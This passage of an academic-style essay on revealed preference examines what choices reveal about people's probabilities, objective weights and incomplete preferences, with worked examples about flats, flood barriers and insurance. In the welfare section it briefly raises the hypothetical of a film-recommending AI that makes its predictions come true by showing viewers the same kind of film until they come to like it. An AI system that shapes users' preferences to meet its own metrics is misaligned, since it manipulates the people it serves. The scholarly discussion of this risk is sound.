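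Choukhmane and Earnest then put these beliefs into a simulation of how households save and invest over a lifetime. When households differed only in their beliefs about stocks, expecting stock returns to be one percentage point higher raised the share of savings they invested in stocks by 3.09 percentage points. When all their beliefs varied together as in the survey, the increase was 2.45 points. An analyst who ignored the other beliefs might wrongly conclude from this weaker response that people were more averse to risk than they are. Other beliefs can also strengthen a response. The effect of expected wage growth on spending was about 12 percent larger when all beliefs varied together.

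These figures come from simulated households that act optimally on their beliefs, so they don't show how strongly real households respond. The survey answers are also noisy. When people answered the question about stock returns twice in the same session, the correlation between their two answers was only about 0.5.

People who are optimistic about stocks also tend to be optimistic about housing, but they don't necessarily expect the two to rise and fall together. An investor can expect high returns from both and still think that housing will hold its value if stocks crash. Beliefs about how stocks and housing move together are the ones that matter for the two projects, and they affect how risky a portfolio seems. In January 2026 the survey asked about these beliefs separately, for example by asking what would happen to house prices if the stock market fell by 10 percent. On average, people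 thought that stocks and house prices were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. But the standard deviation of their answers was 0.57, so two people with identical portfolios may have very different ideas of how much risk they are taking.

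## What can choices reveal about trade-offs between several objectives?

Someone looking for a flat may want both quiet and a good location, and has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Decision analysts usually model this with an additive utility function. They score each option on every objective, multiply each score by an objective weight, which says how much that objective counts against the others, and add up the results. For a tenant who scores flats from 0 to 10, the utility of a flat is

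U = w × quietness + (1 − w) × location,

where w is the weight on quietness.

### How each choice narrows the weights

Suppose the tenant chooses a flat with scores (8, 2), which is quiet but far from the centre, over one with scores (5, 6). If the choice was optimal, 8w + 2(1 − w) ≥ 5w + 6(1 − w), so w is at least 4/7 (about 0.571). The tenant also chooses (7, 5) over (9, 1), so 7w + 5(1 − w) ≥ 9w + 1(1 − w), and w is at most 2/3 (about 0.667). Any weight between these limits fits both choices. A point of quietness is therefore worth between 1.33 and 2 points of location.

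Interpreting these weights requires knowing the scales. If the analyst scored location from 0 to 100 instead, a weight of 0.6 on quietness would become about 0.94, even though the tenant's tastes hadn't changed.

More choices can narrow the range of possible weights but can't reduce it to a single value. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) notes that a set of strict preferences fits either no utility function of a given form or infinitely many. A tenant who found (8, 2) and (5, 6) equally good would have a weight of exactly 4/7, but a single choice can't show that someone is indifferent.

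A single mistaken choice can make the analyst's range for w wrong. Suppose the tenant's true weight is 0.65, and when tired they pick (4, 7) over (6, 4). They lose only a quarter of a point of utility, but their choice implies that w is at most 0.6. The range shrinks to 0.571–0.6, which excludes the true weight, and nothing in the record indicates a mistake.

The analyst is more likely to notice a bigger mistake. If the tenant picks (3, 6) over (6, 4), w can't be more than 0.4, and no weight fits all three choices. Dropping the choice of (3, 6) restores the old range. Dropping the choice of (8, 2) also removes the contradiction, but then w can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

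Analysts often deal with contradictions by looking for the closest fit. The method in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) finds a utility function that deviates as little as possible from the person's stated preferences. For the tenant, minimising the total shortfall in utility gives a weight of 0.571. At that weight, choosing (3, 6) was a mistake of 0.86 points. Any weight that made that choice correct would make choosing (8, 2) a mistake of at least 1.2 points. Minimising the total shortfall is reasonable, but it assumes that small mistakes are more likely than large ones.

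A contradiction may also mean that the model is wrong. A tenant who picks (4, 4) over both (9, 1) and (1, 9) would need a weight of at most 0.375 and at least 0.625. The tenant may have made no mistake and may simply dislike flats that are terrible in one respect.

### What holds for every compatible weight

A more flexible model can allow for such a tenant by giving each objective its own curve, so that a rise in quietness from 1 to 4 can matter more than a rise from 6 to 9. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, say that describing these curves directly takes people too much effort. Analysts therefore usually infer the curves from comparisons between a few options. Many sets of curves fit the same comparisons, and they can lead to different recommendations about the remaining options.

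Robust ordinal regression, which Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, applied to additive utility functions, keeps all the compatible functions instead of picking one. An option is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every compatible function, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. Here is how this works for the tenant's original range of 0.571–0.667:

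| Flats | Weight at which they are equally good | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 4) and (4, 6) | 0.5 | (6, 4) is necessarily preferred |
| (4, 9) and (6, 4) | 0.714 | (4, 9) is necessarily preferred |
| (9, 2) and (6, 7) | 0.625 | Either is possibly preferred |

An analyst can advise the tenant on the flats in the top two rows without knowing the exact weight. The analyst could next ask about the bottom row, because the tenant's choice between (9, 2) and (6, 7) would cut the range at 0.625. As Greco and colleagues point out, each new comparison adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones, so the two sets gradually converge. Comparisons in which one flat is better on both objectives don't help, since any positive weights would give the same answer.

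"Necessarily" here means "according to every function in the model". If the tenant's utility can be any increasing curve for each objective, (6, 4) is no longer necessarily preferred to (4, 6), because the tenant might not care whether quietness is 4 or 6. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* shows that a narrower model supports every prediction of a wider one, and possibly more, as long as some function in the narrower model still fits the choices. An analyst can therefore get more definite advice by making stronger assumptions, whether or not they are true.

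The scores may also be uncertain. Corrente and colleagues extend the method to options whose scores lie in an interval, and look for preferences that hold for every compatible function and every possible score. Suppose the analyst knows only that the tenant expected the quiet flat to score between 7 and 9. Choosing it over (5, 6) implies a minimum weight of 0.667 if they expected a 7, but only 0.5 if they expected a 9, so the analyst can conclude only that the weight is at least 0.5.

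### The price of a life in a flood

The results of many public decisions depend on events that nobody can predict. Suppose an official pays $10 million for a barrier that would save five lives if the river flooded this year and would have no other effects. Let q be the official's probability of a flood and v the value they place on a life, in millions of dollars. Buying the barrier makes sense if 5qv ≥ 10, so the purchase shows only that qv is at least 2.

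An official who thinks a flood has a probability of 0.5 and values a life at $5 million would buy the barrier, and so would one who thinks the probability is 0.1 and values a life at $25 million. Both would pay up to $12.5 million, so we couldn't tell them apart by offering the barrier at other prices or by offering barriers that save a different number of lives. A critic who thinks the official puts too low a value on life might actually disagree with them about the probability of a flood.

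The analyst could try to measure q with bets. Suppose the official would pay up to $12.5 million for the barrier, and is indifferent between $1 million if there is a flood and a 0.2 chance of $1 million from a roulette wheel. If money is worth the same in both states, q is 0.2 and v is 12.5. But after a flood the city would have to rebuild, and might need money more. Or it might receive so much disaster aid that it needed money less. The same choices then imply different answers:

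| Value of a dollar in a flood, compared with dry weather | Probability of a flood | Value of a life, in dry-weather dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as much | 0.33 | $6.25 million |
| The same | 0.20 | $12.5 million |
| Twice as much | 0.11 | $25 million |

In every row, a life saved in a flood is worth $12.5 million of the money available in a flood. The bets therefore reveal one trade-off, between lives and money in the same state. They don't reveal how the official would trade lives in a flood against money in dry weather, which matters because the official has to pay for the barrier whether or not the river floods.

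Other objectives add unknowns. If the barrier also protects 200 homes, the purchase shows only that q × (5 × value of a life + 200 × value of a home) is at least 10. If the barrier might fail in the worst storms, what we can infer also depends on how likely the official thinks it is to fail in floods of different sizes.

### The combined argument

The official's case combines several problems that make choices hard to interpret. The general argument has three premises. First, the only evidence is choices between acts that do not affect the probabilities of the states. Second, the chooser maximises expected utility, and utility in each state is a weighted sum of known scores on several objectives. Third, the analyst has no other information about the probabilities or about whether the weights are the same in every state.

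1. Write p(s) for the probability of state s and w(i, s) for the weight on objective i in that state. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states and objectives, of p(s) × w(i, s) × the act's score on objective i in state s. Each choice shows that this sum is at least as large for the chosen act as for the rejected one.
2. The probabilities and weights enter the sum only as products, p(s) × w(i, s).
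3. The analyst can therefore replace the probabilities with any other positive ones and rescale the weights in each state to compensate, as with the wife's insurance. So choices don't identify the probabilities, or how much an objective counts in one state compared with another.
4. Rescaling multiplies all the weights in a state by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratios within that state. Choices can reveal these ratios, but a finite number of strict choices gives only a range for each.
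5. If some of the choices may have been mistakes, even these ranges depend on what the analyst assumes about error.

Choices alone therefore never identify the complete set of probabilities and weights, but step 4 still leaves the analyst with information about trade-offs within each state. That information may be enough for someone who wants to know only how the official would divide a relief budget during a flood.

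The easiest premise to challenge is that the analyst has no information about whether the weights vary. If the weights are the same in every state, a large enough variety of choices can identify both the weights and the probabilities. With several objectives, the analyst can partly test whether the weights are the same. If a life is worth $12.5 million when both the life and the money are at stake in a flood, but $8 million when both are at stake in dry weather, at least one of the weights must vary. If the two figures are equal, the weights on lives and money could still both be twice as high in a flood as in dry weather.

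An analyst who only wants to predict choices can avoid separating beliefs from tastes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a program learn one utility for each act as a whole. In their example, an online shop's employee decides whether to refund customers who may be lying. The program could learn to imitate the employee without determining whether the employee was trusting or merely generous.

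### Do people have fixed weights?

The tenant may not have the exact weight that the analyst assumes and is trying to find, because they may never have decided how much quiet is worth. Economists say that a person has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. One way to model this is to give the person a range of weights and say that they prefer one option to another only if it is better under every weight in the range.

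Robust ordinal regression uses a similar calculation, but its range describes what the analyst doesn't know, so more choices should narrow it. A range that reflects the tenant's own indecision won't disappear with more data.

An undecided tenant's choices also reveal much less. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a choice directly reveals a preference only if we assume preferences are complete. Suppose the tenant rejects a flat only when another is better under every weight in their range. Choosing (8, 2) over (5, 6) then shows only that the top of the range is at least 0.571, and choosing (7, 5) over (9, 1) shows only that the bottom is at most 0.667, so a range from 0.1 to 0.9 would fit both choices.

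Under uncertainty, people may be undecided about either the facts or their values. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. One official might be sure that the probability of a flood is 0.2 but be unable to say whether a life is worth $5 million or $15 million. Another might value a life at exactly $10 million but think that the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. For both, the probability multiplied by the value of a life ranges from $1 million to $3 million, so neither can decide about the $10 million barrier. A choice about an ambulance service that was certain to save five lives for $40 million, or $8 million per life, would tell them apart. The official who values a life at $10 million would buy it, and the other would still be undecided.

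Some evidence suggests that the weights people give to objectives depend on how researchers ask. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48 percent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good. The researchers inferred from these answers that only 12 percent preferred the complete clean-up.

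Choosing the complete clean-up implies that the extra cleanliness is worth at least $500,000 a year, so the two methods lead to very different conclusions about the public's weights. Cailloux and Destercke take such reversals to show that people often have no clear preference to report. People may instead have a clear preference that one of the methods distorts, but the experiment doesn't show which one.

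### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use a thought experiment to tell indecision from indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a small pay rise for the lawyer would make the legal career better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. The careers are therefore not equally good, and philosophers call them incommensurable.

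A tenant whose weights run from 0.45 to 0.65 shows the same pattern. They can't decide between (8, 2) and (5, 6) because the two flats are equal at a weight of 4/7 (about 0.571), which is inside that range. Raising the quiet flat's score to (9, 2) moves the point of equality to 0.5, which is still inside the range, so they remain undecided. A tenant with a weight of exactly 4/7 would be indifferent at first but would take the quiet flat after the change.

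The argument depends on transitivity. Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone more confident in completeness can use the same case to reject transitivity instead. If people must always prefer one option or be indifferent, then Raz's chooser is indifferent between the original careers. The improved legal career is better than the original but not better than the musical one, so transitivity fails. Raleigh says we need an independent reason to keep one principle and give up the other. Raleigh also cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter in which most people's answers to hard cases seemed to violate transitivity.

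*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish options that are truly incomparable from options for which words like "better than" are vague. It may be indeterminate whether the tenant's weight is 0.5 or 0.6, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

A choice may be hard even when the chooser knows enough about the options. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) retells an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet, cares only about which tastes better to them, and finds neither better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but they still don't find it better than the sorbet. They seem to have nothing left to find out. Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Goodman points out that if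 this is possible, choosing the pie doesn't show that the person thinks it at least as good as the sorbet.

### Telling indecision from indifference

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can sometimes reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or undecided. The analyst has to know every option the person would accept from each menu, not just the one they take. An indifferent person accepts or rejects the two options together whenever both are available, while an undecided person may accept both from one menu but only one of them from another menu that also contains both.

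The undecided tenant would accept either (8, 2) or (5, 6). If (9, 2) is also available, they reject (8, 2), which is worse on the first objective and equal on the second, but still accept (5, 6). A tenant who was indifferent between (8, 2) and (5, 6) would reject both and take (9, 2).

This test can reveal indecision but can't confirm indifference. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), Gerasimou points out that someone who always accepts or rejects two options together might be undecided between them, and would make the same choices as someone who is indifferent. Gerasimou's own test lets people postpone a decision. It assumes that they choose when one option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise wait, so they accept both options if they are indifferent and neither if they are undecided.

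Gerasimou tried this on 282 people, who chose from 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could select as many pairs as they liked. At the end, each participant made a final choice from one of the 50 menus, drawn at random for each person. They also received £2.40 if they kept to a pair they had selected earlier, or £1.20 if they switched to another. Half the participants could postpone a choice, and received £2.10 if they did. Anyone who selected the whole menu got a random pair from it, so people with a favourite had a reason not to select everything.

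Gerasimou reported in 2026 that maximising a utility function best explained the choices of 33 percent of participants, and maximising incomplete preferences best explained those of 22 percent. None of the models was a good fit for the remaining 45 percent or so. People who could postpone decisions chose more consistently than those who couldn't, which suggests that some apparent mistakes in other experiments come from forcing people to choose. But people may also postpone a choice because they are tired, and results from an experiment with gift cards may not apply to decisions about careers or flood barriers.

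### Machines that weigh objectives

Engineers often give a machine exact weights for its objectives even when no person has such weights. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes self-driving cars that choose a path by minimising a weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers set these weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights represent a considered ethical judgement. An analyst who watched such a car long enough could estimate its weights quite accurately, but would learn only how the engineers had tuned it.

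Wang argues that agents designed as optimisers can't recognise incommensurable options. Given two options, an agent that uses a weighted sum always finds one better or both equal. Other agents list every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Given a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, such an agent would list both, because the cake tastes better. The list also doesn't distinguish equally good options from incommensurable ones.

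This criticism applies to agents with a single set of weights, or none. A program that kept a range of weights and reported when different weights led to different choices could pass the small-improvement test, and Wang considers an ensemble as a possible solution. Wang thinks an agent would find it harder to resolve a hard choice than to identify one. People sometimes resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference. An agent would have to change its own objectives, and it isn't clear that we should let it.

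### Learning weights from behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that learns from what people do how well actions serve each value and how much weight each person gives it. They assume that people combine their values in a weighted sum. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

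The drivers' weights were harder to learn when the objectives were correlated. If every route that saves ten minutes also saves a litre of fuel, a driver's choices show how much the two savings are worth together but not how much each is worth. To separate them, the analyst needs some routes that are fast but use a lot of fuel, or slow but use little.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, make this an explicit assumption. Their theorem requires comparisons that vary independently on all the objectives. It also assumes that a weight vector governs the person's preferences and that their errors follow the softmax rule. The number of comparisons needed is then roughly proportional to

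d × log(1/δ) / ε²,

where d is the number of objectives, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of comparisons, and halving the error quadruples it. The proof also treats the options' scores as known, which for the official would mean already knowing their probability of a flood.

The assumption that the person has weights for the objectives is harder to check. Developers of AI language models often ask people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently when asked again.

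Suppose the tenant with weights from 0.45 to 0.65 tosses a coin whenever they are undecided. They will choose equally often between (8, 2) and (5, 6), which implies a weight of 0.571 under softmax, and between (9, 2) and (5, 6), which implies a weight of 0.5. A program that has to fit both results will estimate a weight between the two and treat the discrepancy as noise. More comparisons will make the estimate more precise, even though the tenant has no exact weight.

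## When does the ambiguity matter?

Choices don't separate the wife's probabilities from her utilities, but how much this matters depends on the analyst's purpose. An insurer may want to predict which policies she will buy. An adviser may want to tell her which one to buy, or buy it for her. A government may want to judge whether a programme would make her better off.

Two descriptions fit the fact that she is indifferent to paying $10,000 for $100,000 of cover. In the equal-value description, a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, and her probability that he stays paralysed is 0.10. In the triple-value description, a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't, and her probability that he stays paralysed is 0.25.

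### Predicting what she will choose

Tsakas calls it "no big deal" to assume state-independent utility when predicting a decision maker's insurance choices, because every description that fits her past choices gives the same predictions. The predictions still agree after she receives new evidence, as long as the descriptions agree on how likely that evidence is in each state.

Suppose a scan gives a bad result for 60 percent of patients who stay paralysed and 30 percent of those who recover. A bad result then doubles the odds of paralysis. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9 in the equal-value description, a probability of 0.18, and from 1:3 to 2:3 in the triple-value description, a probability of 0.40. Before the scan, the expected gain from buying the policy equalled the expected loss. After a bad result, the expected gain is twice the expected loss in both descriptions, so she buys.

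To see why this always works, let L(s) be the probability of the evidence in state s. Bayes' rule multiplies her probability for the state by L(s) and divides it by P(e), the overall probability of the evidence. The term for state s in an act's expected utility becomes

p(s) × L(s) × u(s, f(s)) / P(e) = w(s, f(s)) × L(s) / P(e),

where w is the product of probability and utility that her earlier choices revealed. Both descriptions have the same w, up to a choice of unit. They may differ on P(e), but dividing every act's expected utility by the same positive number doesn't change which act is best.

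Both descriptions even imply that she would pay the same amount for the scan. If she plans to insure only after a bad result, the equal-value description gives an expected gain of 0.10 × 0.6 × 90,000 = 5,400 and an expected loss of 0.90 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 2,700, so the scan is worth the difference, $2,700. The triple-value description gives a net gain of 6,750 units of utility. Each dollar spent on the scan lowers her utility by 0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 units, so the scan is again worth $2,700.

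The two descriptions can lead to different predictions when the analyst uses the woman's probability on its own. Tsakas gives the example of predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Suppose a travel agent has found that families in the woman's position book once they are at least 80 percent sure of a recovery. The equal-value description then implies that she will book, and the triple-value description implies that she won't. Researchers who study wishful thinking have the same problem. If the doctors put her husband's chance of recovery at 0.75, she is too optimistic under the equal-value description and exactly right under the triple-value description.

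Baccelli mentions another exception, which Edi Karni identified. In some situations where people respond strategically to one another over time, the state-independent description can predict the wrong behaviour.

### Advising someone who has the odds wrong

Suppose an adviser has consulted a neurologist and puts the probability of paralysis at 0.15. The adviser wants to respect the wife's values while correcting her beliefs. If r(s) is the adviser's probability for state s, the best act for her is the one with the highest value of

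r(s₁) × u(s₁, f(s₁)) + r(s₂) × u(s₂, f(s₂)) + …

Her choices don't reveal u. They reveal w, which is p × u, so the adviser has to replace u with w/p:

[r(s₁)/p(s₁)] × w(s₁, f(s₁)) + [r(s₂)/p(s₂)] × w(s₂, f(s₂)) + …

This sum depends on her original probabilities, which her choices don't reveal either. In the equal-value description, the policy has an expected gain of 0.15 × 90,000 = 13,500 and an expected loss of 0.85 × 10,000 = 8,500, so she should buy it. In the triple-value description, the expected gain is the same, but the expected loss is 0.85 × 3 × 10,000 = 25,500, so she shouldn't.

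The table shows the most she should pay for $100,000 of cover in each case:

| Source of the probability | Paralysis, equal-value | Paralysis, triple-value | Highest price, equal-value | Highest price, triple-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her original belief | 0.10 | 0.25 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Her belief after a bad scan | 0.18 | 0.40 | $18,182 | $18,182 |
| The adviser | 0.15 | 0.15 | $15,000 | $5,556 |

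The scan multiplies her odds of paralysis by the same number in both descriptions, but the adviser's figure replaces her own probability, raising it in one description and lowering it in the other. Since she was indifferent about the $10,000 policy, the adviser needs to know only whether her probability was too low or too high. She should buy the policy if it was below 0.15 and not if it was above.

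Sometimes the adviser doesn't need to know even that. Both descriptions support buying the cover at $5,000 and refusing it at $20,000. They lead to different advice only at prices between $5,556 and $15,000, though other descriptions that fit her choices would widen this range.

The same thing can happen with public money. The official in the earlier example would pay up to $12.5 million for a barrier that saves five lives in a flood. A successor who wants to keep the official's values learns from a new forecast that the probability of a flood is 0.2. The barrier is now worth $5 million if the official thought the probability was 0.5 and valued a life at $5 million, but $25 million if the official thought it was 0.1 and valued a life at $25 million. If the barrier costs $10 million, the successor can't tell from the official's choices whether to buy it.

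If an adviser can talk to the wife, it is easier to give her the figure of 0.15 and let her decide. She can then apply her own utilities without anyone else having to know them. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) distinguishes AI systems that inform people's beliefs in this way from systems that predict their preferences. A system that predicts preferences from past choices learns the products of probability and utility, so it will copy the wife's misjudgements about her husband's prognosis along with her values. The paper treats predicting someone's preferences as equivalent to predicting which option is rational for them. That is reasonable for the rational, fairly well-informed people the paper is about, but not for a client who needs an adviser because their beliefs are wrong.

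Sometimes the adviser is the person whose beliefs we want to learn. Baccelli points out that insurers have few statistics about catastrophes such as epidemics and terrorist attacks, so they usually rely on expert opinion. An insurer who inferred probabilities from an expert's bets could be misled, just as Mrs Smith could be misled by her husband's bets on her operation.

### Judging how well off people are

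Correctly predicting what someone will choose doesn't show that the choice is good for them. Villiger describes a problem, raised by Sharadin, with services that recommend films. A service can get better at predicting a viewer's choices by learning what the viewer likes, or by showing them the same kind of film until they come to like it. Its record of successful predictions could look the same either way.

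In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) observes that most proposed ways of judging welfare equate it with well-being. On that view, choices are evidence about how well someone's life is going, and the analyst has to say when that evidence is reliable. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* lists several competing approaches to judging welfare when people's choices are inconsistent. Some classify certain choices as mistakes, some rely entirely on respecting people's choices, and others use people's answers to questions about happiness.

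Even when people choose consistently, a judgement about welfare may depend on how the analyst separates probabilities from utilities. Suppose two farmers bet $1,000 at even odds on whether it will rain during the harvest. If money is worth the same to each of them in any weather, they must disagree about the probability of rain. Whatever the true probability is, one farmer's expected gain is the other's expected loss. A government might reasonably see little value in such bets.

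But perhaps both farmers think the probability of rain is 0.4, and rain would ruin the first farmer's crop, so money would be worth twice as much to that farmer if it rained. The first farmer then has an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 × 1,000 = 800 and an expected loss of 600. The second has an expected gain of 600 and an expected loss of 400. The bet is then a form of insurance that benefits both farmers, and banning it would harm them. Baccelli notes that some results about combining people's preferences under uncertainty depend on whether those people share beliefs. An analyst who can't identify the farmers' beliefs can't apply those results to their bet.

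Some judgements about welfare would be impossible even if the analyst knew the right probabilities. Suppose a government could give the wife $5,000 or pay for a treatment that raises her husband's chance of recovery by one percentage point. To compare the two, the government would have to know how much she values his recovery itself, and it can't learn this from her insurance choices or from Tsakas's proxy method.

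### Is a preference more than a pattern of choices?

So far we have assumed that the wife has a real probability and real utilities, which her choices do not reveal. Some economists and philosophers deny that decision theory needs real probabilities or utilities of this kind.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates three ideas called "revealed preference". The first is the research programme that Samuelson began, which now provides tools such as Afriat's method for constructing utility functions from choices. The second is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The third is behaviourism about preferences, the view that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose. The opposing view, mentalism, is that a preference is a state of mind that helps explain choices.

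Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give the best-known defence of the behaviourist position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They accept that psychology can inspire economic models, but they reject using brain research to refute those models or adopting happiness as a new standard of welfare. In their view, economists study choices because their data consist of choices. *How mindless is standard economics really?* replies that standard economics already uses other evidence, because parts of its content cannot be revealed by any general procedure for observing choices.

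Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a different reason for behaviourism. People choose out of habit, on impulse or after long thought, and researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If a preference is only a summary of choices, one theory can cover all these cases without making claims about the chooser's mind.

Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary states of mind. Consider someone who usually drinks coffee but has tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. These choices are consistent only if the options are described in more detail, such as "coffee on a morning with no important meeting". Other mornings may require further details, such as whether there is enough coffee left for a flatmate. On an ordinary morning, the person probably just wants the taste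 of coffee and never forms an attitude to the fully described option, yet they could still be acting rationally and for a reason.

Mentalists can give a simple example of a choice that doesn't match a preference. Beck retells Thoma's story of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An analyst who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions. To infer the right preference, the analyst has to know what Sam believed.

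Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this point and proposes, as a limited concession, that analysts should describe the options as the chooser sees them and include a feature whenever believing it to be present or absent would change the choice. A preference can still be a pattern of choices between options described this way. Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choices because they care about it, so the rule indirectly reintroduces their motives. But an analyst could discover that a meeting changes someone's choice of drink without knowing why, so Beck's objection is more of a problem for explaining why the rule works than for using it.

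Mentalists also argue that preferences must be able to cause choices. If preferring coffee just means choosing it, "she chose coffee because she preferred it" explains nothing. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that this objection relies on the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, we can explain a choice by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other choices.

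Daniel Hausman, a leading mentalist, gives a demanding definition of a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a judgement of which option is better once the person has taken everything relevant into account. In a passage that Thoma quotes, Amartya Sen doubts that people in an audience compared the pros and cons of every vacant chair before sitting down. Sen thinks such cases count against behaviourism, because behaviourists attribute a preference to someone who has barely thought about the options. Thoma draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that choosing a chair without much thought can be sensible and that a theory of choice should be able to cover it.

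Some forms of mentalism are less demanding. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which scientists treat as real although they can't observe them directly. On the functionalist version that Beck discusses, a preference is whatever internal state plays a certain part in producing choices. It needn't be conscious, and it could work differently in a person and a pigeon. Functionalists can therefore leave the details of the mechanism open, as Thoma wants, and still say that preferences cause choices.

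Beck uses the coffee drinker to show what this adds. Suppose an analyst has watched this person only on mornings without meetings and concludes that they always prefer coffee. This correctly summarises the observed choices, but it is already wrong as a claim about what produces them, because it rules out a mechanism that responds to meetings. Thoma's behaviourist can say something similar, though, since that account covers what the person would choose as well as what they have chosen.

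The two views also differ on indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are dispositions to choose, and people must always choose something, then preferences are automatically complete. If preferences are judgements, they may be incomplete, because a person may not have made a judgement about every pair of options. The tenant who can't decide between two flats is hard to describe on the simplest behaviourist view, which treats whichever flat the tenant takes as the preferred one.

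### What each side can accept

Behaviourists can accept the argument that choices don't separate probabilities from utilities. For them, the equal-value and triple-value descriptions represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can represent the same temperature. Thoma notes that on a common view, probability and utility are only convenient ways to represent preferences. On that view, there is no hidden fact about whether the wife's probability of paralysis is 0.10 or 0.25.

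This view works well for prediction but causes problems for the adviser. If the two descriptions are equivalent, the instruction "keep her utilities and change her probability to 0.15" has no definite meaning, because she would buy the policy under one description and refuse it under the other. It would also make no sense to say that she has overestimated the risk.

A behaviourist could answer by asking what she would choose if the neurologist convinced her that the probability was 0.15. Most behaviourists count hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, so this gives the adviser a real question about her behaviour. But the analyst would need some way to tell that she was convinced, other than her choice about the policy. Thoma's limited concession doesn't supply one, because it lets the analyst take into account that she knows when the policy pays, but not how likely she thinks each outcome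 is.

Mentalists can say that one of the two descriptions may be true and the other false. On this view, the argument shows a limit on what we can learn from choices. Believing there is a fact about her probability doesn't help the adviser find it, and a mentalist who accepts only choices as evidence is no better able than a behaviourist to say whether she should buy the policy.

Villiger's distinction between two readings of expected utility helps explain why advice is harder than prediction. On the realist reading, people have probabilities and utilities that determine their preferences, and they can use these to work out what to do. On the constructivist reading, which is more common in economics, preferences come first and utilities only represent them. An undecided person then can't use their utilities to decide, because an analyst would have to derive those utilities from the decision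 the person hasn't made yet.

Baccelli argues that economists can't avoid the problem by giving up on beliefs, because too much of economics depends on them. Some results about investment, for example, require assumptions about what investors expect from their assets. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution for people who can't influence the events in question needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Even the assumption that money has the same utility in every state requires such preferences. Stated as a preference, it means that Mr Smith is indifferent between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", and nobody could ever offer him that choice.

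Baccelli supports the claim with the example of a man whose utility for x dollars is x in one state, −x in a second, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. Whether he wants more money and how much risk he will take depend on the state. Known methods that compare bets across states can't recover his beliefs, because his preferences in the four states have too little in common. The example is far-fetched, as Baccelli admits, but a complete solution would have to cover it.

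Baccelli's later work narrows the claim by showing that choices can identify the beliefs of some people who don't maximise expected utility, if we restrict how their utility varies between states. Tsakas's method uses only bets, but it too relies on an assumption about the wife's preferences over states, which ordinary choices can't reveal, so it isn't a counterexample.

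## Can stated beliefs and other evidence fill the gap?

An analyst who can't infer the wife's probability from her insurance decisions could simply ask her for it. Choices reveal the products w(s, x) = p(s) × u(s, x), so anyone who learns p(s) from another source can divide:

u(s, x) = w(s, x) / p(s).

If she says that her husband has a 0.75 chance of recovering, her indifference about the $10,000 policy implies that a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. The same reasoning works for the official who bought the flood barrier, whose bets and purchases fitted three probabilities of a flood, each with a different value of a life. If the official says the probability is 1/3, that leaves only the possibility in which a dollar is worth half as much in a flood as in dry weather and a life is worth $6.25 million in dry-weather dollars.

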